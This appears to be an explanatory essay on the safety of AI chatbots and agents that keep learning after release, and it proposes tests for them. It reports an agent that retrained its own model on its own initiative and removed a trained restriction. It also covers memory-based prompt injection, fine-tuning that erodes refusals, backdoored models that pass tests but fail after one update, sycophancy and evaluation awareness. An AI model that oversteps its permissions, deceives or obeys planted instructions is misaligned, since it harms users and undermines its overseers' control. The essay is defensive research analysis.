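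The researchers also wrote 40 such histories by hand, covering sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all much stronger than the models Williams and colleagues trained. On average, the models followed the rewarded habit against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, and none did so without the histories. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst. One medical agent responded to a gunshot wound by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing. Because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, these rates don't measure how often ordinary experience would have the same effect, but the refund case arose in simulated conversations.

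### Harmless lessons that weaken refusals

A chatbot can also become less safe when every example it learns from is harmless and correct. The reason lies in what fine-tuning measures. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives the usual formula:

L(θ) = −E[log π(*y* | *x*)]

Here *x* is a request from the training set, *y* is the answer the developer wants, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to that answer. E is the average over the training set. Training lowers L by making the wanted answers more probable. If the set contains only cooking questions, L depends only on how the model answers those questions. Whether the model refuses to explain how to build a bomb doesn't affect L, so training can make that refusal less likely while L keeps falling.

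Researchers detect this by sending the model the same harmful requests before and after training and comparing the share it answers unsafely. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), researchers trained three audio models on harmless recordings from four datasets, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. This was close to a worst case, because the researchers chose recordings for their closeness to harmful material. A random month of users' conversations should do much less damage. Still, a filter that removes harmful examples would have let all of the recordings through.

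The audio models could still detect harmful requests after the training, but they no longer refused them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* similarly proposes that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that turns safety training into refusals. If so, the developer may be able to restore refusals without reteaching the model about harm.

Complaints about mistaken refusals seem to be an especially risky kind of feedback from sensible users. Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and when people reasonably complain, the developer might train the model to answer those requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines a deliberate version of this, in which researchers write harmless requests that a model at first refuses, train it on ordinary answers to them, and study when the new willingness carries over to harmful requests. A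 developer that corrects mistaken refusals therefore needs to recheck that the model refuses harmful requests, even though nobody complained about those refusals.

Training on a narrow fault can also have broad effects. Shao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jan Betley and others, in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley's team chose the insecure code deliberately, but sincere users could supply something like it, because a programmer who sees that a program runs may approve it without noticing a missing security check. It is a separate question whether scattered approvals of that kind would have the same effect.

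*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) extends the concern to models that handle images. In one example, researchers fine-tuned a model on a dataset of faces, and it then described an unrelated picture as a skydiving scene. An automatic judge gave this reply a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless examples, the model's reply scored 55, though it was judgemental and relied on stereotypes. This is a single example, and the recovery was only partial. The skydiving description may also be a sign of a broken model more than a misaligned one, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

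### Agents that improve themselves

A self-improving agent produces much of its own training material, so its developer has less control over what it learns. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such agents are moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. Shao and colleagues tested several kinds of these agents and found that each became less safe.

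A model can become less safe through further training even when no users are involved. In Absolute-Zero training, a model invents coding puzzles and tries to solve them, and a program runs the code to check the answers. Shao and colleagues compared models of 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after this training, and all of them had become less safe. They also ran the training themselves for 200 steps on two of the smaller models, testing them with 400 harmful requests every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. Some of these were "base" models, which by convention have not yet had the safety training of a finished chatbot, so there was less safety training to undo. But safety also declined in a finished Llama model with 70 billion parameters after it trained on planning tasks generated by a language model.

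Forgetting was more dramatic in SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks based on its recent failures. After this training, the agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites. It had practised completing tasks, and in the short run a refusal looks much like a failure to complete one.

Some agents became less safe without any change to their weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters, work through a standard set of programming problems three times and summarise its strategies. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious programs. It refused 99.4% of them without the summaries and 54.4% with the summaries in its context window. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Refusals fell by more than successful attacks rose because some replies neither refused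 nor produced working malware. The agent had collected advice on fixing software, and apparently nothing in the programming problems had called for a refusal.

In another experiment, a program searched for the best arrangement of steps for solving coding problems. The best arrangement it found was to make three attempts and combine them, which a reviewer checking for signs of harm would probably have approved. But with this procedure, the refusal rate on the same malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed attempt, which can be the most dangerous one when the request is to write malware.

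Agents also stored faulty tools for later use. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent did a harmless task first and then a similar one where security mattered. It acted unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average across eight models. The paper's introduction gives over 76%, but its detailed results show 76% only for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier and purpose-built test cases. Shao and colleagues say larger studies in realistic settings are still needed.

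### An agent that retrained the model it ran on

In September 2026, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from the AI lab Irregular, described an agent that responded to ordinary complaints by changing model weights on its own initiative. One copy of an openly available model ran an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language called kelp, and another copy ran a coding agent that maintained the application. The model had never learned kelp, and the application initially scored 0% on test queries.

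Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make sure the system handled their queries, but did not mention training. The agent concluded that the shared model was at fault, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version, which also replaced the model that later copies of the agent would run on.

In a second experiment, Irregular trained the model to decline questions about certain fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that the agent wrote a program to generate training examples containing the competitors' names, so it didn't need to get the answers from a model that refused to give them. Training on those examples removed the restriction. Users who complain that a chatbot refuses too much may well be right,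 but they can't know which refusals the developer intended.

Irregular also planted six made-up secrets in the training data. The retrained model could reproduce three of them (a fake access key, an email address and a home address) without access to the original files. Since every service that shared the model received the update, a secret from one service could appear in another's responses.

The experimental conditions favoured this outcome because the agent had the weights, training tools and permission to put a new model into service. Few customer-service chatbots have any of these. Irregular found that agents proposed training less often when there was an obvious way to repair the application, and that they completed the whole update less often than they proposed it. The experiments show what can happen if a company gives one agent all that access, which it may do because each permission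 is reasonable for maintenance work.

### Repairs and their limits

Meta's work on BlenderBot 3x showed that conversations with the public can help make a chatbot safer if researchers also train it on examples specifically about safety. Safety training given after a model has become less safe works much better in some cases than in others. When Shao and colleagues gave a short round of it to a model trained with Absolute-Zero, the share of safe replies rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the Absolute-Zero training. This is some evidence that lost refusals are not always easy to restore.

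Simple instructions did better. Telling the coding agent to treat its stored strategies as references and decide independently raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. The same approach reduced the average rate of harmful reward-seeking in the handwritten histories from 71.8% to 51.4%. The largest gain came when agents considered adopting software with hidden malicious code. One Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 7.28% to 69.0% after the researchers told it to assess the software's safety first.

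A developer can also protect a chatbot's refusals during training. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) proposes a method that reinforces refusals as part of the fine-tuning objective, which then penalizes losing them. The method is designed for harmful training data, but the objective also lacks this penalty when the data are harmless, unless the developer adds it.

Another option is to discard changes that don't work. The model at Illinois that edited its own weights could test each edit before submitting it. In eight sessions that The Rio Times describes, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. But those tests were in mathematics, so they would not have caught an edit that improved the model's algebra while making it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

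The most encouraging results come from Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5, working as an automated researcher, had found a way to repair safety failures in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods it proposed involved training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. To get these answers, Sonnet 5 often adjusted the model's internal activity directly instead of just asking the model to be less flattering.

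Anthropic's technical report covers ten kinds of failure. For deception, the best method preserved the model's other abilities, still worked in an audit with longer conversations, and worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Anthropic tested its own models, and the researchers began with a list of failures and a way to measure each one. OpenAI's release process in April 2025 did not include such a measure for sycophancy.

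## What do developers promise about a chatbot that remembers its users?

Retraining can repair a model's weights, but it doesn't change the notes that a chatbot with persistent memory keeps about each user and acts on. Companies promise that users control these notes and that the chatbot will be careful with sensitive ones. They have published much more about how well their chatbots remember than about how safely they behave after months of storing notes about users.

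### From a remark to a reply

Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d’IA « frontier »* explains that a memory feature usually needs a store outside the model, rules about what to keep, and a search that runs before the reply. A user can ask the chatbot to remember that she is vegetarian, for example. Often, though, the model selects what to keep, as BlenderBot 3 did, or a separate program reads recent chats and rewrites a summary of the user.

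The search commonly converts each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the new message, and picks the notes whose numbers are closest. From a store of 400 notes, it might copy five into the context window above the user's message. The model processes them with the rest of the context and can't reliably distinguish a fact about the user from an instruction. The user can usually view and delete notes on a settings page, but the page doesn't show which five affected a particular answer.

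Suppose a man tells his chatbot in March that his doctor fusses too much and that he wants straight answers. The chatbot saves a note, "prefers direct answers, dislikes medical caveats". In August he asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his new blood-pressure tablets. Without the note, the chatbot says that the two can interact badly and that he should ask a pharmacist, but with the note it may say that an occasional dose is fine. The model's weights haven't changed since March, and a developer that tested the question with no stored notes would have recorded a safe answer.

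### Control, sensitive facts and testing

All the large companies promise users control over what their chatbots remember. When OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, it said users could view and delete memories, switch the feature off, or use a temporary chat that created no memories. In April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on past conversations in general, which is harder for users to inspect because the list of saved memories doesn't show what ChatGPT takes from those conversations. Google turned on a memory feature in Gemini by default in August 2025, with a setting to turn it off. When Anthropic brought memory to individual subscribers that October, it showed them an editable summary and kept separate memories for separate projects.

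In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can work across a user's apps. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as learning from conversations and "getting sharper along the way", and promises users that they decide how much access it gets. That promise covers what Muse can reach, but not how users can correct what it has concluded about them.

Developers' promises about sensitive information cover different things. In 2024 OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering things like health details unless the user asked, which limits what the chatbot stores. Google said in January 2026 that Gemini would try not to make unprompted assumptions about such matters, which limits what it infers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) says the company trained its newest models to avoid sharing private information without permission. That promise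 would still allow a chatbot to store a user's diagnosis and bring it up with that user every week.

Anthropic made the most relevant statement about safety testing, saying it had examined whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating or help people get around its safeguards, and had adjusted the feature as a result. These are the right things to look for, but in its announcement Anthropic gave no figures and did not say how much stored memory Claude had during the test conversations. Google said it had tested its January 2026 version extensively, and warned users to expect some "over-personalization". For example, Gemini might infer from hundreds of photographs of a man at a golf course that he loves golf, when he only goes because his son plays.

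### Muse Wonder's memory score

Meta made memory a selling point when it released Muse Wonder and the more powerful Muse Wonder Full on 12 October 2026. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), a post on its research site, Active Memory keeps a user's context and looks up whatever is relevant to the current task. Clubic reports that a Meta researcher said in the launch video that the team had worked hard to make the model remember what matters to people for months.

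The published evidence is a score on MemoryBench, a test Meta designed. Clubic reports that the test uses conversations of 64,000 to 100,000 tokens, full of distractions and details that update or contradict earlier ones, and that another language model grades the answers. The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an editorial on an automated news site, reports scores of 85.6 for Muse Wonder, 81.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.4 for GPT-6 Astra.

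It also points out that Meta's paragraph on the test omits the number of questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, chance alone would often produce a four-point gap between equally good models on a 100-question test, but seldom on a 1,000-question test. Meta also ran the rival models without adapting its prompts or tools to them, which may have lowered their scores.

The test also doesn't cover months of conversation. 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, at roughly three-quarters of a word per token. Someone who exchanges 2,000 words a day with a chatbot, counting both sides, would reach that in about five weeks, and an agent that reads its owner's email could reach it in days. A conversation of that length also fits inside the context window of many current models, so a model might do well by rereading the whole text, without having to choose what to save for months later.

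Handling contradictory updates helps safety in one respect, since a chatbot that acts on an outdated address or prescription can do harm. But MemoryBench scores recall, so the chatbot in the ibuprofen example would get full marks for remembering that the man dislikes medical caveats.

### The report that Meta promised

At the launch, Meta had already published a model card and said that a full report with additional safety evaluations would be available "soon". Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) describes Meta's risk assessment, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and people losing control of AI systems. Meta could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, but judged the risk in all these areas to be moderate or lower with them. A chatbot could be judged acceptable in all these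 areas and still talk a lonely user out of seeing her friends.

The fuller report does not seem to have appeared by early December, about seven weeks after the launch. Press accounts of the model card mention no safety test with months of accumulated memory. Meta may have run one without publishing it, or it may have started every safety test with an empty memory store. Until Meta publishes such a test, its claim that Muse Wonder is its "most aligned model to date" gives no assurance about how the model behaves towards someone who has used it for months.

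The delay is longer than it was for Meta's earlier reports. In April 2026, Meta promised safety reports that would explain how it tested its models and where its evaluations fell short. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on an earlier model, is dated 20 days after that model's release, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* came out the same day as Muse Spark 1.1.

The first of these reports gives some idea of what the missing one might contain. It has sections on sycophancy and on contextual privacy (roughly, whether a model shares information only where appropriate), but none named for memory. It also includes a finding by Apollo Research, an outside testing group, that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested) the group had yet seen. Meta's follow-up found that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them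 about dangerous capabilities. An empty memory might be one clue that a model is being tested, since someone who has used a chatbot for months has a history with it. That is a guess, but it is another reason to test with a full memory.

### What experiments with memory have found

Memory can make a model more sycophantic. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without that context. They checked whether models affirmed the user too readily or reflected the user's own views. A memory profile, a short summary of the user like those that commercial products keep, produced the largest increases in affirmation, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable when given invented context unrelated to the user, so part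 of the effect may come simply from having a long conversation in the context window. Models reflected a user's views more only when they could infer them.

The study followed only 38 people for two weeks, and the models are from 2025. But its design is closer to real use than most, because the people were real and nobody wrote the histories to mislead. OpenAI thought memory had worsened the flattery in some cases after the GPT-4o update, and the study suggests that this suspicion about memory was justified.

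The evidence on refusals comes mostly from agents. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused almost every request for malware until it could read its own notes on fixing software. Its weights did not change. Those notes were about work, whereas a personal chatbot's notes are about its owner. They might weaken refusals differently, by supplying an innocent explanation for a request that would otherwise look dangerous. For example, a note that someone is a nurse makes a question about lethal doses seem routine, even if she made that up or later becomes suicidal.

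The evidence on emotional reliance is thinner. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have driven the use. The trial also did not compare a chatbot that remembers with one that forgets. People probably grow more attached to a chatbot that remembers to ask about their mother's operation, but a developer who claims that memory is harmless in this way has no more evidence than a critic who claims it is harmful.

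### Notes that someone else has written

An attacker can also write to a chatbot's memory. A web page or email that the chatbot reads may contain text disguised as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. Without memory, the harm normally ends with the conversation. If the text causes the chatbot to save the instruction, it returns in later sessions, after the page is closed and when the user has no reason to be suspicious.

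In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content could plant a lasting memory in ChatGPT that made the Mac app send the user's later conversations to an outsider. OpenAI closed the route used to send the conversations, but its fix did not stop untrusted content from creating memories.

When users share a memory, an attacker doesn't need a malicious page. In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, Dong and colleagues (2025) posed as an ordinary user who could only send questions to an agent that learned from a shared record of past jobs. They got misleading records into the store in over 95% of attempts. Over 70% of the attacks then changed what the agent did for a later user as intended, for instance by making it consult the wrong patient's file. A store with many honest records should be harder to corrupt than the ones they tested. Keeping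 each user's memory separate prevents this attack but would not have helped against Rehberger's, in which the victim's own chatbot wrote the note.

Meta's report on Muse Spark shows how quickly a test of this danger can go out of date. In one standard prompt-injection test, attacks succeeded against Muse Spark 11.7% of the time, compared with 3.0% or less for three rival models. Meta called such results a baseline for the future, not an assessment of the current product, because most of the attacks assumed that users had connected outside tools, which they had not yet done. Less than five months later, Meta launched Muse, which runs on a Muse Spark model and is built to use people's connected tools. Meta had updated the model by then, so the 11.7% figure may no longer apply.

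Meta had also built a separate system, Sentinel, which decides whether to allow an action Muse proposes, block it or ask the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worried about people approving requests by reflex. Sentinel could stop a planted note from sending an email. It would be less useful against a note that only biases Muse's advice, because Muse doesn't need approval to give advice.

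### Whose information is it?

In 2022, visitors to BlenderBot 3 could untick a box to keep their conversations out of Meta's research. Meta's default has hardly changed, as Axios reports that the company can use queries to its models unless the user turns this off. By late 2025, OpenAI and Google had similar defaults for consumer chats, and Anthropic had begun asking its users to choose, with the switch set to "on" by default. However, Muse may have access to its user's calendar, documents and messages, whereas BlenderBot 3 had only the few messages a visitor typed.

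Much of what users share with a chatbot concerns other people, who never saw a consent box. Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, shows the problems this can cause. The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched it in December 2020. The company also ran apps to which people uploaded their KakaoTalk messages, often exchanges with a partner, to have their relationships analyzed. It trained Iruda on some 9.4 billion of those messages from about 600,000 users, and had the chatbot choose its replies from about 100 million sentences written by young women. Users soon found that Iruda produced what looked like real names and addresses. Scatter Lab suspended it after about three weeks, amid complaints about privacy and the chatbot's remarks on minorities.

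Scatter Lab's users had agreed to terms that mentioned using data to develop new services, but the partners whose messages they shared had not. In April 2021, South Korea's privacy commission decided that even the users had not given real consent, because people seeking advice about a boyfriend could not have expected a chatbot to repeat their messages. It fined the company about 103 million won (roughly $93,000).

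The same difficulty has returned with agents. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The employee did not recall giving Muse access, and her sister had not agreed to any. A colleague found that Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal*, Ireland's data protection regulator has already got X to stop training AI on information about third parties that its agent, Grok Bot, collected from users.

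Reuters also found employees who feared that Muse was mixing up users' accounts. One was using it for fishing weather and tide times when it also gave him the balances of two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. Meta said that such cases were isolated, that many were hallucinations (details the model had made up), and that it had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish which explanation was right.

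A user can't tell an invented balance from a stranger's either, because the two look the same. Meta could check by searching its records for an account with that balance. Meta says each agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from the others. That should make a leak less likely, but it doesn't rule out a mix-up in a shared part of the service. The cases come from the Muse agent as a whole and don't test Muse Wonder's memory.

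### Deleting a note and deleting a lesson

Deleting a stored memory is fairly simple. The developer removes the record, the search no longer finds it, and the chatbot's next reply is what it would have been if the record had never existed. But the fact may survive in a summary or in the original conversation, from which the chatbot can learn it again, so OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to delete both the memory and the chat. Deletion also can't undo an email that the chatbot already sent because of the memory.

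Weights have no such record to remove. In its simplest form, each step of training changes them by a small amount:

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − η · *g*(*x*ₖ, θₖ₋₁)

Here θₖ₋₁ stands for the weights before step *k*, *x*ₖ is the material used at that step, and η sets the size of the step. The gradient, *g*, points in the direction that would make the model do worse on that material, so training subtracts it. Suppose a user's message was part of step 1,000 out of 50,000. The message also slightly altered the 49,000 steps that followed, because each later *g* depended on the weights at that point, so subtracting what step 1,000 contributed would not fully remove the message's influence. To remove it exactly, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before step 1,000 and repeat the rest of the training without the message, which it can't do for every deletion request. Methods that need less computation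 train the model to stop producing the information, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.

Most messages have too little influence on the model to matter, but some leave a recoverable trace. The model that Irregular's agent retrained, for example, could reproduce three of six planted secrets. A user who deletes a memory from a product that also trains on chats by default may therefore have removed only the copy she could see. Iruda had a store of sentences and a model trained on a much larger collection, and in January 2021 Scatter Lab said that it would destroy both.

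## What should testing before release establish?

A developer that can't reliably remove a lesson from a chatbot's weights has good reason to find out before release what the chatbot might learn. The usual tests cover only the checkpoint tested, but if the chatbot keeps learning after release, people could encounter any state that learning can produce from that checkpoint.

The tested state, S₀, consists of the chatbot's weights and stored memory. After a first batch of experience, *e*₁, the update procedure U produces a new state, S₁ = U(S₀, *e*₁). A second batch produces S₂ = U(S₁, *e*₂), and so on. Even if experience could take only ten forms at each step, twenty steps would allow 10²⁰ different histories, and nobody could test all the resulting states. But the developer can test U itself by running it many times on realistic and hostile material and measuring how often the chatbot starts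 to behave badly.

### Same answers before training, different answers after

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that black-box tests, in which the tester sees only a model's answers, cannot reveal how well S₀ will respond to updates, no matter how many questions the tester asks.

A toy model shows why. It multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second. In one version both weights are 1, and in the other they are 10 and 0.1, so both return their input unchanged and no test of their outputs before training could tell them apart. Suppose we then train each for one step, with a step size of 0.1, on an example where the input is 1 and the wanted output is 2. Given the same input again, the first version returns 1.21 and the second returns about 11.

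The proof works similarly with whole matrices of weights, chosen so that one step of training on harmless material produces a forbidden answer picked in advance. Bakman and colleagues then trained language models to pass safety tests but misbehave after a single update on harmless material. They did this for privacy, refusals and honesty, and could hide more misbehavior in larger models.

Researchers built these models to fail, so the experiments show that such models can exist but give little evidence of how often ordinary training produces them. A developer that trained its own chatbot has less reason to worry than a customer who gets one from a stranger. But neither can find out how the checkpoint will respond to training by questioning it, so both have to train it and observe the result.

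### Two proposals for testing the learning

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose doing this systematically. They describe a chatbot by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). Learning changes both over time, and they call the resulting path a trajectory. They want evaluators to map where trajectories can lead and how likely each outcome is, and to forecast where a particular copy of the system is heading.

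The mapping happens in a sandbox, a closed test environment where many copies of the system learn in parallel over many sessions. Evaluators can script what each copy experiences, let simulated users react to its answers, or let the system choose its own next step. At intervals they pause learning to run capability and safety tests. The records then serve as training data for a "predictive monitor", a program that estimates the system's later behavior from its present state and coming inputs.

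Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from users for six months. It gets better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers discuss them with it. Other users object when it refuses requests, and because most of them have honest reasons, it learns to give way. Barez suggests regulations requiring developers to keep a system within a measurable distance of the tested version, retest it automatically if it goes beyond that distance, and log what it learned. He also suggests separating the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn.

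Barez's most distinctive idea is to inspect the model's internal mechanisms. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produce refusals, a program could check them after every batch of updates. This might take less work than asking thousands of questions, and it might catch damage before it showed in the answers. Barez says the tools for this don't exist yet, because present methods describe a model that isn't changing.

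The two proposals do not independently support each other, because Barez co-wrote the position paper and Pacchiardi commented on Barez's draft. Barez sets memory aside because a developer can delete a harmful document. Pacchiardi and colleagues are right to include it, because reading its own notes made Shao and colleagues' coding agent refuse much less often.

Neither proposal includes a cost estimate. Pacchiardi and colleagues say only that testing after every step of learning is infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. In the slides for the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the researcher Stephanie Chan similarly considers present evaluation methods too expensive to repeat continually.

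### Objections

An output filter can block toxic language however the chatbot came to write it, but Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a learning system may acquire abilities and habits the filter's designers never considered. Some filters read a model's internal representation of a text, which takes little compute. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that these filters rely on the representation staying nearly the same when the model changes. It simulates small shifts in the representation and reports "catastrophic collapse" in its subtitle. A separate classifier that reads only the finished text avoids this weakness.

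Another objection is that evaluators already fine-tune and attack models before release to see what they might become. I think this objection has considerable force for batch updating, because the developer can test each new checkpoint before releasing it. Pacchiardi and colleagues also leave a developer's new versions outside their main argument. Testing the update procedure still helps with batch updating, because it shows what to look for in the next batch, but it matters much more for online updating and memory.

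The hardest objection is that forecasting may be impossible. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different results. A learning system may also settle into any of several stable habits. If a chatbot's early users happen to enjoy flattery, it may drive away the people who would have marked flattery down, and then stay flattering, while another copy settles into candour. If every sandbox run began with candid users, testers would never see the flattering version. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that one pair of diverging runs can prove the problem exists, but no number of well-behaved runs can rule it out. They reply that the extent of the problem can be studied empirically, and that developers can choose update rules that damp differences or limit how much experience builds up between tests. That seems fair, but it implies that sandbox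 tests are better at finding unsafe update procedures than at certifying safe ones.

Repeated testing could make the results less reliable. Chan warns that a model that repeatedly faces the same evaluations may fit itself to them. In the sandbox design, evaluators can prevent the model from learning directly from the tests by testing a copy with learning switched off and then discarding it. But a developer that keeps the updates that score best will still select for good scores over time, so some of the questions have to be new each time.

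### What the developer should have to demonstrate

**Updates move behaviour only so far.** For this the developer needs a measure of movement. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, offers a simple one:

D = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with request *x*, such as answering or declining, and D is the share of requests on which two consecutive versions differ. A change may be an improvement, so a difference only marks a request for someone to inspect. D also misses cases where both versions answer but only the earlier one is correct, so *RADE* pairs it with a check on correctness.

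Comparing only consecutive versions can hide slow drift. If each nightly update changes the outcome for a different 0.5% of requests, the chatbot will treat 15% of requests differently after thirty nights, even though no single night's change looked alarming. The developer should therefore also compare every version with a frozen copy of S₀. *ContinualDrive* (2026) does this for the software that plans a self-driving car's route. It scores each update against the starting checkpoint, counts the cases that got worse, and reports the worst stage, which an average would hide.

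**A coordinated group can't steer the chatbot.** Red-teamers need many accounts and several weeks, because the attacks in the earlier poisoning experiments took either a long time or many accounts. People are good at inventing attacks but can't repeat them hundreds of times, so the developer could have a human team attack one or two copies of the chatbot for six weeks as they learn, turn the best attacks into scripts, and run the scripts against many fresh copies to see how often they succeed. It should raise the number of hostile accounts until an attack works and publish that number. Reporting a percentage of users would be misleading, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. To test memory, the scripts should also plant instructions in web pages and emails.

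**Refusals survive ordinary learning.** In this test, simulated users make harmless requests for recipes, code and advice, and some complain, often reasonably, when the chatbot declines. At intervals, the tester freezes a copy of the chatbot and sends it harmful requests that never appeared in the learning material. Metamorphic testing, which Chan suggests, helps here by checking that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a chatbot that won't help one user make a poison shouldn't help another who says he's a night-shift worker. If refusals do fade, the developer can change the learning procedure. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that the examples that pushed the weights to change most did the most harm to safety training. Selecting examples with a weaker effect on the weights reduced the damage but required 51%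 more computation.

**The chatbot gains no dangerous ability beyond the tested level.** Ordinary conversation is a poor test of this, because few users talk about pathogens or malware. The developer should let some copies learn from the most instructive lawful material it can find, such as months of chats with security researchers, and then repeat the tests used to establish the level at release. It should also give some copies a dangerous lesson split into chemistry questions that look harmless. The developer should run these tests on a version without safety training too, because a chatbot that declines to answer may still have the ability.

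**One user's private data do not reach other users.** A tester can plant invented secrets, as Irregular did, but place them in some users' conversations. Once the chatbot has learned from those conversations, the tester can try to extract the secrets from other accounts. If a secret is a random ten-digit number, the chatbot has one chance in ten billion of guessing it, so a single correct answer is strong evidence of a leak. The frozen copy, which never learned from the conversations, should not produce any of the secrets.

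**Rollback works.** The developer should deliberately damage a copy of the chatbot without telling the monitoring staff, and time how long they take to notice and restore it. Restoring only the weights may leave behind notes that the damaged version wrote, while restoring the memory as well may bring back notes that users have since deleted. The developer should check for both problems, then confirm on the usual tests that the restored chatbot behaves like the original.

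### Three thousand trials and one run

A chatbot that fails on average once in every 1,000 trials has about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of passing 3,000 in a row. A developer that sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, when no failures occur, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

The rule holds only if the trials are independent, and trials from one learning run aren't, because they share the same history. Suppose an update procedure ruins one run in ten, and a chatbot from a ruined run gives unsafe answers to a fifth of harmful requests. Over many runs the failure rate is 2%. But a developer that takes all 3,000 trials from a single run has a 90% chance of picking one that wasn't ruined. It would then see no failures and claim a rate twenty times lower than the true one.

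What counts as a run depends on whether users share updates. If each user has a separate memory, 3,000 simulated users are 3,000 runs, and the rule applies fairly well. Even then, a rate of 0.1% among 500 million users would mean half a million people whose chatbot had gone wrong. If all users update one shared set of weights, 3,000 simulated users make only one run. To get a second, the developer has to start again from S₀ with different users in a different order.

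### One design with numbers

A developer might want to let a chatbot that updates its shared weights every night on that day's ratings learn for 30 days between full tests. The developer needs to know whether the chatbot's refusals will last that long.

The developer starts 60 copies from the same checkpoint. Each copy talks to its own 2,000 simulated users once a day for 30 days, which makes 60,000 conversations per copy and 3.6 million in total. Every five days the developer saves each copy, switches off its learning and sends it 1,000 harmful requests. A frozen copy of the original answers the same requests repeatedly to show how much the score varies by chance.

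Suppose the frozen copy gives an average of five unsafe answers per 1,000. The developer decides in advance that a run fails if any test of 1,000 answers produces 15 or more unsafe ones. An unchanged chatbot would reach 15 by chance in about one in 4,400 tests. Across 360 tests (60 runs, each tested six times), the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8%. If a copy's true rate has risen to 20 per 1,000, each test has about a 90% chance of detecting the increase.

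The developer should also check that the tests can detect damage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes such a check. The researchers fine-tuned models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful, from none to all, so they knew how much drift their instrument should find. A single overall score would have missed the change, which was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. Here, five extra runs with a known amount of bad ratings would be enough. Another 60 runs could include the red team's scripted attacks, with results kept separate from those for ordinary use.

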